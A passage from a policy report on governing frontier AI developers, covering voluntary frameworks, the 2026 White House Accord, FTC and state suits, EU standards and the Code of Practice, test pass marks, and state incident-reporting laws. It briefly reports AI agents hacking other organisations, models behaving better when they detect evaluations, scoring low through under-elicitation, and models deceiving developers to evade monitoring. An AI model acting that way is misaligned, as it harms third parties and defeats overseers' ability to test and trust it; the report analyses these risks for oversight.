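| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

The gap is widest for governance, which includes who makes decisions and who audits them. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero for internal audit. Companies can reasonably say that nobody yet knows how to estimate some risks from AI, but other industries worked out how to organise an internal audit long ago.

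The overall scores depend heavily on the standard used. Stelling and colleagues call their benchmark aspirational. They gave Meta 21 per cent, while another assessor, AI Lab Watch, considered a wider range of evidence and gave it 5 per cent. SaferAI had also helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third.

Stelling and colleagues assessed only what companies wrote, so a high score does not guarantee good conduct. For example, xAI promised in its framework to share evaluation results but released Grok 4 without a model card, the document that usually reports them. A draft of the framework also set specific capability thresholds. Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded those for cyberattacks, and the final framework, published in August, omitted them. Whatever xAI's reasons, a company that sets its own limits can remove them after a model exceeds them.

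### Anthropic withdraws a promise to pause

Anthropic had promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the highest-scoring framework in that comparison, to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped the pledge in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic built the new policy around published safety roadmaps and risk reports instead.

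The argument for the change is that if a developer stops alone, it may lose its position to a less careful rival without making anyone safer. A promise that the company would abandon under pressure is also worth little, and replacing it with one it expects to keep is at least more honest.

However, Transformer, a publication on AI policy, headlined its article *The end of voluntary pauses*. Stelling and colleagues, who had assessed an earlier version of Anthropic's policy, had already warned that companies could weaken standards together if they measure their risks against those of competitors. If two leading developers both adopted Anthropic's condition and neither had a significant lead, neither would have to pause, however dangerous their models became. The condition is also hard to reconcile with the Seoul promise, which Anthropic signed and which makes no exception for a company with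 a close rival.

A joint slowdown would address the argument from competition. *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (Keith, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September 2026 for the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. But companies that agree to slow down may face antitrust claims. Crowell & Moring report that plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to "pace" AI development.

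### The White House Accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's preferred term for AI. They did so after a summer in which OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI systems had hacked other organisations. The wording quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) sets out four layers of control:

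1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. They cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should ensure that models do not hack other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
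4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the internal teams and the auditor and ensures that the company fixes the problems they find.

On 3 December, administration officials and the companies agreed on deadlines, which the White House published in a statement reported by CNA (2026). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire its external auditor and announce a process for putting the controls in place. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The companies also "will aim to" have a board committee meet by then to review compliance, which is a weaker promise than the others.

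An auditor hired in December may have no minimum standards to check against until the end of January, when the board committee is already supposed to be reviewing compliance. And if each company writes its own standards, the six auditors may check different things.

The six questions introduced for the DNA screening policy give these answers for the Accord:

| Question | Answer in the White House Accord |
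|---|---|
| Whom does the rule bind? | Nobody in law; six companies have signed |
| What brings them under it? | Their signature, although the text speaks of every company "training and deploying frontier models" |
| What exactly must they do? | Set up the four layers of control, with details left to later standards |
| Who can check, and with what access? | An auditor that the company hires, with whatever access the two agree on |
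| What follows a breach? | No formal penalty; Trump calls the Accord "morally binding" |
| Who pays for the regime and updates it? | The companies, which will hire the auditors and meet regularly to set standards |

The Accord improves on the 2023 commitments, which had no way to monitor whether companies kept them. An outside auditor may discover a failure the public could not see, and a board committee can order managers to fix it. But none of the four layers requires a company to show its audit to the government or the public, so outside researchers could struggle to confirm compliance, as Wang and colleagues did with the 2023 commitments. How much an auditor discovers will also depend on its independence and access, as it does when the law requires an audit.

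Trump suggested that a committee of about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise", according to AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. AP noted that the companies had already taken or promised some of the Accord's steps. Shri Narayanan of the University of Southern California told AP that the Accord was intended to balance regulation with the freedom that innovation needs. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center argued that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks. The signatories agreed that "over time, it may make sense" to turn the steps into law.

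### How a promise can acquire legal force

A voluntary promise can have legal consequences if it misleads customers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the US ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. If a developer tells customers that it runs a particular test but does not, the FTC can argue that the developer deceived them, even if no federal statute requires the test.

The FTC confirmed on 30 September 2026, the day after the companies signed the Accord, that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. The Indian Express' *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms* reports that the agency had taken early steps before OpenAI's July disclosure of the attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. In October the FTC sent civil subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI, its spokesperson confirmed in CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic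 and OpenAI over safety incidents*.

Each subpoena runs to more than 50 pages and demands marketing materials as well as records of safety incidents and safeguards, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*. The FTC needs both for a deception case because it must compare what a company claimed with what it did. The FTC confirmed the investigation but did not say whether it had found any violations.

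State attorneys general have gone further, with eight states suing OpenAI on 14 October under their own consumer protection laws. They seek penalties and orders to stop allegedly misleading claims about ChatGPT's safety (Mint, *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?*, 2026). The states allege that OpenAI marketed the chatbot as safe but designed it in ways that exposed children and other vulnerable users to serious risks (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*, 2026). OpenAI answers that no system is perfect and that it has introduced protections for different age groups. The suits cite cybersecurity incidents but focus on harm to individual users rather than catastrophic risks, and the states still have to prove their claims.

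A side effect of deception law is that a company can lower its legal risk by promising less, or by writing "may" instead of "will". The law firm WilmerHale already advises companies to think carefully before making voluntary commitments and to check that the commitments match what they tell regulators. Stelling and colleagues accept that detailed commitments may expose a company to liability, but regard that exposure as the accountability safety frameworks are supposed to provide. If enough companies follow WilmerHale's advice, however, future frameworks will contain fewer promises to enforce.

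Putting a promise in a contract makes it more directly enforceable, because the other party can sue if the company breaks it. A hospital that buys an AI service could require a yearly safety audit and reserve the right to cancel if the developer fails it. The Accord's auditors will also depend on their contracts for access to models and records. But the parties to a contract can agree to drop a clause, and an outsider harmed by the model usually has no right to enforce the contract.

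Prosecutors can also give weight to a promise when they decide whether to charge a company. On 3 December 2026, the Justice Department issued nine pages of guidance on how it will assess companies' use of AI (Smalley, 2026, *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*). The department cited the Accord and told companies to have rigorous internal controls and be ready to explain how they track risks, what they have authorised their AI to do and how managers learn of incidents. A signatory that never formed its internal team would struggle to answer such questions. Because the guidance is for companies in general, it may also spread some of the Accord's ideas to firms that did not sign it.

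Under the guidance, prosecutors may also give a company credit for a serious compliance programme even if it "fails to prevent misconduct", and early detection and self-reporting count in the company's favour. Instructing an AI system to follow the law does not by itself prove that a programme works.

But the department said that its guidance creates no new legal obligations. Prosecutors must still show that a crime was committed, and unplanned behaviour by an AI system does not by itself make a company criminally liable. Prosecutors will look for willful participation or willful blindness. A developer that honestly underestimated its model could therefore cause great harm without committing an offence.

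The FTC can act against some unfair practices even where a company promised nothing, such as failing to take reasonable measures to protect consumers' data. But it needs a connection to consumers, which may be hard to find when a developer uses a model only internally. Deception law also does little when a company openly withdraws a promise. Once Anthropic had announced its new policy, customers could no longer claim that the company had led them to expect a pause under the old terms.

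Neither the FTC nor the Justice Department can make a company sign the Accord, and neither has a general power to decide whether a truthfully described safety threshold is too lax. Their cases also tend to begin after something has gone wrong, which is too late if a model has already helped someone release a pathogen.

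## Writing safety standards that can be checked

To judge whether a company's safety threshold is too lax, an official needs something to compare it with, such as a technical standard. Standards bodies have published several AI standards since 2023, but most describe how a company should organise itself, and few set a result that a model must achieve.

### Checking the company or checking the product

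A management standard sets out the procedures a company must have. The best-known one for AI is ISO/IEC 42001:2023, which requires an organisation to adopt an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks, keep records, audit itself and correct any faults. An outside certifier can check all of this by reading documents and interviewing staff. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had been certified. Certification is evidence that the company has a process for managing risk, but it does not show how much its models would help someone grow a virus, because ISO/IEC 42001 has no test for that.

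A performance standard sets a required result and leaves the method to the manufacturer. Under EN 1078, the European standard for bicycle helmets, a laboratory drops a helmet with a dummy head inside onto an anvil, and the peak deceleration must not exceed 250 times the acceleration of gravity. The laboratory can check this without knowing who manages risk at the helmet company, but it needs a measurement closely related to injury, a test that other laboratories can repeat, and an agreed limit.

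AI has nothing comparable for most of its dangerous capabilities, so committees have written management standards instead. The committees could borrow from decades of work on quality management, and procedures do not become obsolete when a new model appears. Companies also find procedures easier to agree on, since any company can comply by hiring staff and writing documents, while a performance limit might keep a company's product off the market.

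A company can follow every procedure in a management standard and still release a dangerous model. But basic management standards would expose some failings, such as the lack of internal audit that SaferAI found in most companies' safety frameworks.

### How a standard becomes binding

The EU has the most developed system for giving standards legal force. *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* explains that the AI Act borrowed this system from product safety law, unlike earlier EU digital laws such as the General Data Protection Regulation. A standard goes through six steps:

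1. The European Commission asks the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write it. The Commission made its first request for AI standards in 2023 and later revised it.
2. Experts in a joint committee, JTC 21, draft the text and try to reach consensus.
3. National standards bodies comment and vote on the draft, a stage known as the enquiry.
4. The national bodies hold a formal vote on the final text.
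5. CEN and CENELEC publish the standard, and their members must adopt it as a national standard. Companies are still free to ignore it.
6. The Commission checks the text against the act. If the two match, it cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

The last step creates a "presumption of conformity". A company that follows the cited standard can expect authorities to treat it as meeting the legal requirements the standard covers, unless they have evidence that it does not. A company that uses another method must show that the method meets those requirements.

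EN 18286 was the first AI standard to complete all six steps. It covers quality management systems for providers of high-risk AI, such as software for hiring or law enforcement. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it became applicable on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) notes that providers who implement the standard are presumed to comply with Article 17 of the act, which requires such a system. ISO/IEC 42001 covers similar ground but doesn't carry this presumption, so a certificate is only supporting evidence in Europe.

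Standards can also gain force in less formal ways. Legislators can refer to standards without specifying one, as in California's SB 53, which requires large developers to explain how they incorporate national and international standards into their safety frameworks. A large customer can make an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate a condition of purchase.

A court can also use a standard to decide whether a company took reasonable care, but following the industry's usual practice is not a complete defence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a US appeals court held the owners of two tugs liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. Few tugs carried radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand reasoned that a whole industry may take less care than it should. An AI developer that followed a weak industry standard could lose a lawsuit for the same reason.

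### The EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI

The most advanced general-purpose models are not yet covered by a harmonised standard, which is the EU's term for a standard written at the Commission's request. Their providers can use the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025. The Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting, and nearly 1,000 participants took part (Hill, 2025, *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*). The transparency and copyright chapters are for all providers of general-purpose models, while the safety and security chapter is only for providers of models with systemic risk. Its lead drafters assumed that about 5 to 15 companies would need it, according to their statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

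A company that follows the safety chapter first writes a framework. For each major risk, it defines tiers based on measurable capabilities, including at least one that its model has not reached, and estimates when a future model might reach the next tier. The company must give the Commission's AI Office an unredacted copy of the framework within five business days of confirming it.

Before release, the company identifies the model's risks, including four named in the Code: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It tests the model with "at least state-of-the-art" evaluations, estimates the probability and severity of harm, and compares the result with its own criteria, leaving a safety margin. If the risk is unacceptable, the company must add safeguards and repeat the assessment before going ahead. It then sends the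 AI Office a report justifying its decision to release the model.

After release, the company must normally give enough independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. It must not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and it can usually delay publication of their findings by at most 30 business days. It must review its framework at least once a year.

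These are substantial duties, but the company decides how much risk is acceptable. The drafters considered including key performance indicators but warned in the *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) that the final version would not contain any. Most of the firm numbers in the safety chapter's rules on frameworks and testing are deadlines. An official can easily establish that a report is late, but to show that a company set the wrong limit on acceptable risk, the official would have to rebut the company's own justification.

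Even the management duties leave room for interpretation. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) covers a single commitment, about who in a company is responsible for risk. It divides the work into oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance, and provides a detailed checklist. The checklist will help an inspector find out whether somebody holds each responsibility and has the staff and money to carry it out, but not whether that person made the right decision about a model.

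*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, lists 21 signatories to the full Code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list.

Companies have the same legal duties under the AI Act whether or not they sign the Code. A signatory can show that it meets them by pointing to the Code, which the Commission and the member states' AI Board have confirmed as adequate, and the Commission promises it a lighter administrative burden. A company that does not sign must demonstrate compliance by other means. If it refuses, it is breaking the Act, and the Commission has been able to fine it since August 2026.

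The act originally also let the Commission approve a code and give it "general validity" throughout the EU. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, replaced that paragraph in July 2026. The new wording, in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires the Commission to assess the codes' adequacy and publish the result, but does not include the power to give a code general validity.

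### Late standards for high-risk systems

The EU planned to apply most of its duties for high-risk AI systems from August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices from August 2027. Companies were supposed to have harmonised standards by then, but JTC 21 fell behind.

In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC adopted emergency measures to speed up the development of standards. If national bodies approved a draft at the enquiry stage, the committee could skip the formal vote and leave any comments for the next version, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). A smaller group would finish the most delayed drafts. Several committee members warned that the measures could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences, the law firm CMS reports. A faulty standard would be a particular problem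 in the EU because companies that followed it would gain a presumption of conformity.

The Commission had not cited any of these standards in the Official Journal by the original August 2026 deadline. It cited EN 18286 in October. The other two documents in the table below are drafts that reached the enquiry stage in May.

| Document | What it covers | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | The provider's quality management system | Cited in the Official Journal; gives a presumption of conformity with Article 17 |
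| prEN 18228 | How the provider manages risks | Draft, at enquiry from May |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity of AI systems | Draft, at enquiry from May; publication planned for January 2027 |

Of the three drafts, the cybersecurity one, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282*, is the closest to a performance standard. According to its catalogue entry, it will provide objective criteria for deciding whether a technical or organisational solution adequately meets a goal related to a vulnerability. Whether two inspectors would reach the same verdict will depend on how precise those criteria are.

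The Digital Omnibus postponed the duties for high-risk systems in areas such as hiring, credit and policing to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028. The recitals of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) give the late standards as one reason that compliance had become more burdensome than expected. But the new dates are fixed, so the duties will apply even if the standards are late again, as Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out.

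The delay will also have a lasting effect, because a high-risk system put on the market before the relevant date generally has to comply only if its design later changes significantly. A company that launches hiring software in November 2027 and leaves it largely unchanged may therefore never have to meet the duties, although systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

Some manufacturers have a further reason to want the missing standards. EU law lets manufacturers of certain products assess conformity themselves if they follow harmonised standards. Under the amended AI Act, they can keep this option for a high-risk AI product only if standards or official common specifications cover all the act's technical requirements, such as those on risk management, data and accuracy. EN 18286 is not enough because it covers the quality management system, which is a separate duty.

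CEN and CENELEC plan to publish the cybersecurity standard in January 2027. If they do, and the Commission takes three months to cite it, as it did with EN 18286, companies will have about eight months to apply it before December. Any delay in publication would quickly reduce that time.

In October 2026, the Commission proposed reforms to reduce the average time to write a European standard from about six years to four, according to Prompt Media's *Comisia Europeană propune reducerea de la șase la patru ani a timpului* (2026). The reforms would also let companies use some intermediate results to demonstrate conformity before a standard is finished. Four years is still longer than the EU took to negotiate the AI Act, which the Commission proposed in 2021 and the EU published in July 2024.

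### Can an AI evaluation have a pass mark?

Even with faster procedures, regulators cannot set a performance standard for frontier models without a test to support it. A law that forbids releasing a model that scores above a set limit needs a test that measures danger accurately, is hard to manipulate and stays useful for years. Current evaluations have trouble with all three requirements.

Suppose a regulator set a limit of 40 per cent on the Virology Capabilities Test, which has 322 questions about practical problems in virus laboratories. Götting and colleagues (2025), who created it, reported that OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8 per cent. If the questions are a random sample of all those the researchers might have asked, the standard error is:

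√(0.438 × 0.562 / 322) ≈ 0.028

This gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 38 to 49 per cent. The limit is within that range, so the developer could argue that its model had failed by bad luck. Halving the width of the interval would take four times as many questions, or nearly 1,300, and specialists would have to write and check each one. The regulator could instead require the top of the interval to be below 40 per cent, but a model would then need to score just under 35 per cent to pass.

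Allowing repeated attempts would weaken the limit further. A model whose true score is exactly at the limit passes about half the time. If the developer could test it three times with fresh questions, the chance of at least one pass would be about seven in eight.

The calculation also assumes that the questions are sound. Gema and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, found errors in 57 per cent of the virology questions they examined in MMLU, a widely used AI test. A model can lose marks on such questions for correct answers. Even flawless questions measure only knowledge, but the danger depends on whether a person could use the model's advice to complete the work in a laboratory.

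A developer whose model must stay below a danger limit wants a low test score. It can get one without falsifying anything, by giving the model little time, poor instructions or no access to tools. Users who try harder after release may find abilities that the test missed. The Code of Practice requires companies to allow for this "under-elicitation" in their safety margins, but each company decides how large its margin should be.

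A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) tested whether models could tell evaluations from real use in a set of 1,000 prompts and transcripts. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and humans scored 0.92. This shows that models can detect tests, but it does not show that they change their behaviour when they do.

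*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen et al., 2025) found that AI models took fewer covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, when they were more aware of being evaluated. Volkswagen's engineers had to program its diesel cars to reduce emissions during official tests, but an AI model may behave better during tests without anyone having intended it. A good result in a test of behaviour is therefore weak evidence about what the model will do in use.

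Tests also go out of date. In the study by Götting and colleagues, expert virologists averaged 22.1 per cent on questions matched to their specialities, about half of o3's score. o3 would therefore already have exceeded a limit based on expert performance when the test was published. Once all leading models exceed a limit, a regulator cannot use the test to tell which is more dangerous. Scores also stop measuring ability fairly if developers train models on the published questions, even by accident.

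Keeping the questions secret would keep a test useful for longer, but outsiders could not check it. The US executive order of June 2026 takes this approach for cyberattack capabilities, using a classified threshold to identify the models that developers are asked to share with the government before release. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. It proposes bringing in federally funded research centres, which have secure facilities and do not depend on developers for money. This would take extra time, but the government would get a second opinion without publishing the questions.

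For now, evaluations are better suited to triggering further precautions than to certifying a model as safe. A model cannot easily score well on a sound test without the relevant knowledge, so a high score is good evidence of a dangerous capability. A low score may only reflect poor testing or a model performing below its ability. A regulator could therefore require stronger safeguards above a certain score, while treating a lower score as only one piece of evidence for release. It would also need to replace the questions regularly and set an expiry date for each test.

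### Who should write the rules

The difficulty of testing is the best argument for a flexible code. If nobody knows the right measurement, a number fixed in law may be wrong from the start and stay in law for years. The Code of Practice recognises that companies may find better methods than those it describes, and its requirement for "state-of-the-art" evaluations becomes stricter as the field improves. Its lead drafters finished the safety chapter in nine months and recommended a review about every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases.

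The opposing argument is that flexibility lets the industry write its own rules. Developers have most of the technical knowledge and can afford to send experts to years of meetings, while a small charity or university often cannot. Critics of industry influence could cite a statement by Commission Vice-President Henna Virkkunen as evidence. When the Code appeared, she encouraged companies to sign it by telling them that it was "co-designed by AI stakeholders" and "aligned with their needs", according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*.

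Outsiders have also found it hard to see how the formal standards are written. A complainant to the European Ombudsman, who investigates EU institutions, had pressed the Commission on the transparency rules for CEN and CENELEC and the range of experts on JTC 21. On 27 November 2026, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission to make the development of AI standards more transparent, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). The Commission's October proposals would also strengthen standards bodies' obligations to involve small companies, civil society, academics and public authorities.

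The Code requires companies to give outsiders free access to a model with most of its safeguards removed. Few companies would have volunteered to do this, so industry involvement does not prove that a text is weak. The more serious problem is that companies choose their own risk limits. "State of the art" is a demanding standard only while at least one company keeps improving its practices, and Anthropic's withdrawal of its promise to pause shows that a leading company can also weaken its commitments.

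Regulators could leave the testing methods to a code and set the limits themselves for a few of the gravest risks, such as help with biological weapons. They would sometimes have to correct a badly set limit, and they would need enough expertise to defend their limits against companies that know the models better than they do. The Code's lead drafters called for the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 staff and complained that nobody in the office had the job of following developments at the frontier.

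## Imposing duties on AI developers by statute

The EU, California, New York and Illinois have turned many of AI developers' voluntary promises into legal duties. The four laws differ more in how officials can respond to violations than in what companies must do.

### What developers must do

The EU AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose AI model to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. A provider whose model poses systemic risk must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and secure the model and its physical infrastructure, as Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests* explains.

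The three state laws share a template that began with California's SB 53. Illinois's version, enacted as SB 315, requires a large developer to write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must cover how the company identifies dangerous capabilities, protects unreleased model weights and handles models that might evade oversight inside the company. With each new model, the developer must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results. It must also send the state a summary of any assessment of risks from internal use, normally every three months.

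A company may weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Under a law like this one, Anthropic could therefore drop its promise to pause, as long as it disclosed and justified the change.

The EU's duty to reduce risks is stronger because it doesn't depend on what a company has written. If a developer's framework promises only a weak test of whether its model helps people make biological weapons, the developer can comply in Illinois by running that test, whereas EU officials can examine the model themselves and demand better safeguards. New York's legislature voted in June 2025 for a similar rule barring large developers from deploying models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the later amendments replaced that rule with California's approach.

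Stanford Law School's *California's “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) scored the act, SB 53, against ten principles, including safety and accountability, and found only partial or vague alignment. The law's defenders can answer that legislators did not yet know which safeguards to require. Brookings describes SB 53 as a way to build the evidence for future regulation without halting the development of a valuable technology. That defence depends on companies disclosing enough for officials to learn from, and on legislators later acting on what officials learn.

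| Law | Start date | Deadline for reporting an incident | Who enforces it | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Duties from 2 August 2025, enforcement from 2 August 2026; models already on the market have until 2 August 2027 | "Without undue delay" | European Commission, through its AI Office | 3 per cent of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | 15 days; 24 hours if harm is imminent | Attorney general | $1 million per violation |
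| New York RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | Attorney general; a new office in the Department of Financial Services can write rules | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Illinois SB 315 | 1 January 2027 for registration; 1 January 2028 for the framework and audits | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Attorney general; the state's emergency management agency receives reports | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

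The EU dates and fines come from the law firm Wilson Sonsini. Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* gives the California deadlines, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* gives the New York penalties. New York's legislature originally set those penalties ten times higher, at $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

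Illinois also has a gap in enforcement against smaller frontier developers. They must report incidents and publish basic information about new models, but the act's main civil penalty applies only to large developers.

### Reporting incidents

A company that learns of an incident on a Monday morning must report it to New York and Illinois by Thursday morning, but has until the Tuesday two weeks later to report it to California. A longer deadline gives engineers time to find out what happened, but a shorter one lets officials warn other companies while the warning is still useful. The shorter deadline adds little burden in Illinois, because the first report needs only the date, the reason the incident qualifies and a short description, and the company can amend it later.

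The definition of an incident matters more than the deadline. Illinois's law, which closely tracks California's definitions according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
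- a developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk

Under this definition, a company does not have to report the theft of its most dangerous model until someone is hurt. By then, the thief may have made many copies. The attack that OpenAI's agents carried out on Hugging Face in July 2026 might not qualify either. It caused no reported injuries, so it would qualify only if the agents had deceived OpenAI in a way that met the last test, and lawyers could dispute whether they had.

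The EU covers more of these cases. The Code of Practice gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of model weights, whether or not anyone is injured. The AI Act itself sets no fixed number of days for reporting.

The Illinois reports are exempt from the state's freedom of information law. From 2029, the emergency management agency must send the legislature and the governor a yearly report that combines incidents and leaves out companies' names. Secrecy makes it easier for companies to be frank and keeps details of security flaws from attackers. But so few developers are above the threshold that officials may have to make the report very vague to stop readers from guessing which companies it describes.

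### Protecting employees who report problems

A regulator will seldom learn of an incident the developer hasn't reported unless an employee reveals it. Illinois forbids developers to retaliate against "covered employees" who report a serious danger or a violation to the state, a federal authority or a manager able to deal with it. Large developers must also have an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who reported a problem, and inform directors every quarter, leaving out any director or officer whom the report accuses.

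The AI act's whistleblower protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who works on advertising and finds a stolen copy of the model's weights would have to rely on the state's general Whistleblower Act. The AI act's list of recipients for protected disclosures also omits journalists. Retaliation isn't among the breaches that carry the AI act's $1 million penalty, so any remedy may also have to come from the general act.

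The EU's general whistleblower directive covers breaches of the AI Act. The AI Office has opened a secure reporting tool for people who work with providers, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). In New York, the attorney general has encouraged AI employees to come forward.

### An EU case from complaint to fine

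A hypothetical developer with $40 billion in yearly revenue has told the AI Office that its new model gives no useful help with pathogens. A software company that builds products on the model finds that rewording a question gets round the safeguards, and it complains through the AI Office's channel for such companies.

The AI Office would probably begin informally. The European Commission prefers to assess compliance and clarify questions through "technical compliance dialogues", and says it may use its formal powers when these are not enough. If the developer's answers were vague, the AI Office could then formally request test results and records. Refusing the request or supplying misleading information can itself lead to a fine.

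The Commission can evaluate the model if the documents don't settle the matter, or if its Scientific Panel, a body of 60 independent experts, issues an alert about systemic risk. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows the Commission to demand access to the model's weights, its source code and the infrastructure that hosts it, including everything the developer's own employees can access. The Commission can also require the developer to switch off any logging that would record the evaluation, so that the developer can't read the test questions and prepare the model for them.

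The Commission may appoint outside experts to run the tests. It must consider whether they have had contracts with the developer or any other provider in at least the previous 12 months, and the developer may submit reasons for doubting their independence.

If the tests confirm the complaint, the Commission can require the developer to strengthen its safeguards. The developer may also offer commitments, which the Commission can make legally binding. Christoph compares this procedure to settlements in EU competition cases. If the risk remains serious, the Commission can restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it.

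If there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health or safety, the Commission can keep a model off the market without first completing these steps. It needs only a prima facie finding, meaning that the evidence of a breach looks sufficient at first sight. An American state enforcing one of the three laws has no comparable power over a model.

To impose a fine, the Commission opens proceedings and sends the developer its preliminary findings. The developer has at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes. It can read the documents cited in the findings, with business secrets removed, but named outside lawyers and experts can normally see the full file. The Commission can then fine the developer up to 3 per cent of its turnover, or $1.2 billion in this case, and the developer can challenge the fine in court.

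The Commission has five years from the breach to impose the fine. Each formal step in the investigation, such as a request for information, restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years. Time spent in the EU's Court of Justice does not count.

A real case could well take years. Christoph's closest precedent is the Digital Services Act, the EU's law for online platforms. Its main duties took effect for the largest platforms in August 2023. The Commission opened proceedings against X within months but did not fine the company until December 2025. The emergency power matters because a power to fine is of little use against a model that is dangerous now.

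### What the AI Office has done, and with what staff

In August 2026, the AI Office used its new powers over general-purpose models for the first time. It sent formal requests for information to more than 30 providers, according to Global Relay's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices*. Nemko Digital points out that the requests are not findings that any company broke the law. No model evaluation, market restriction or fine under these rules is publicly known to have followed.

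Christoph had argued in May that the office could either establish routine supervision by questioning all the signatories of the Code of Practice or wait for a specific failure. By sending requests to more than 30 companies at once, the office chose something close to routine supervision. Some of these companies had apparently not signed the Code, which had fewer than 30 signatories.

The Commission has also used other laws against AI products. In January 2026 it opened an investigation into X under the Digital Services Act, after sexually explicit fakes connected with its Grok tool appeared on the platform, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). That law applies to AI through the platforms that carry it, so it would not help with a dangerous model that a company sold directly to laboratories.

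Reading more than 30 detailed replies takes specialists, but Christoph describes the unit responsible for models with systemic risk as small. He cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended having at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The AI Office's work has also grown to include supervising AI systems whose provider made the underlying model, and those that are part of the largest online platforms and search engines.

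The office has tried to bring in outside expertise. It can consult the Scientific Panel, and it has appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, as its lead scientific adviser. According to the European Commission, the office has also invited bids for technical assistance, including a contract for testing the safety of AI agents. But the supply of people who can evaluate frontier models is limited, and many of the best qualified have worked for a developer, so stricter independence requirements leave the Commission with fewer evaluators to choose from.

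### Enforcement in the states

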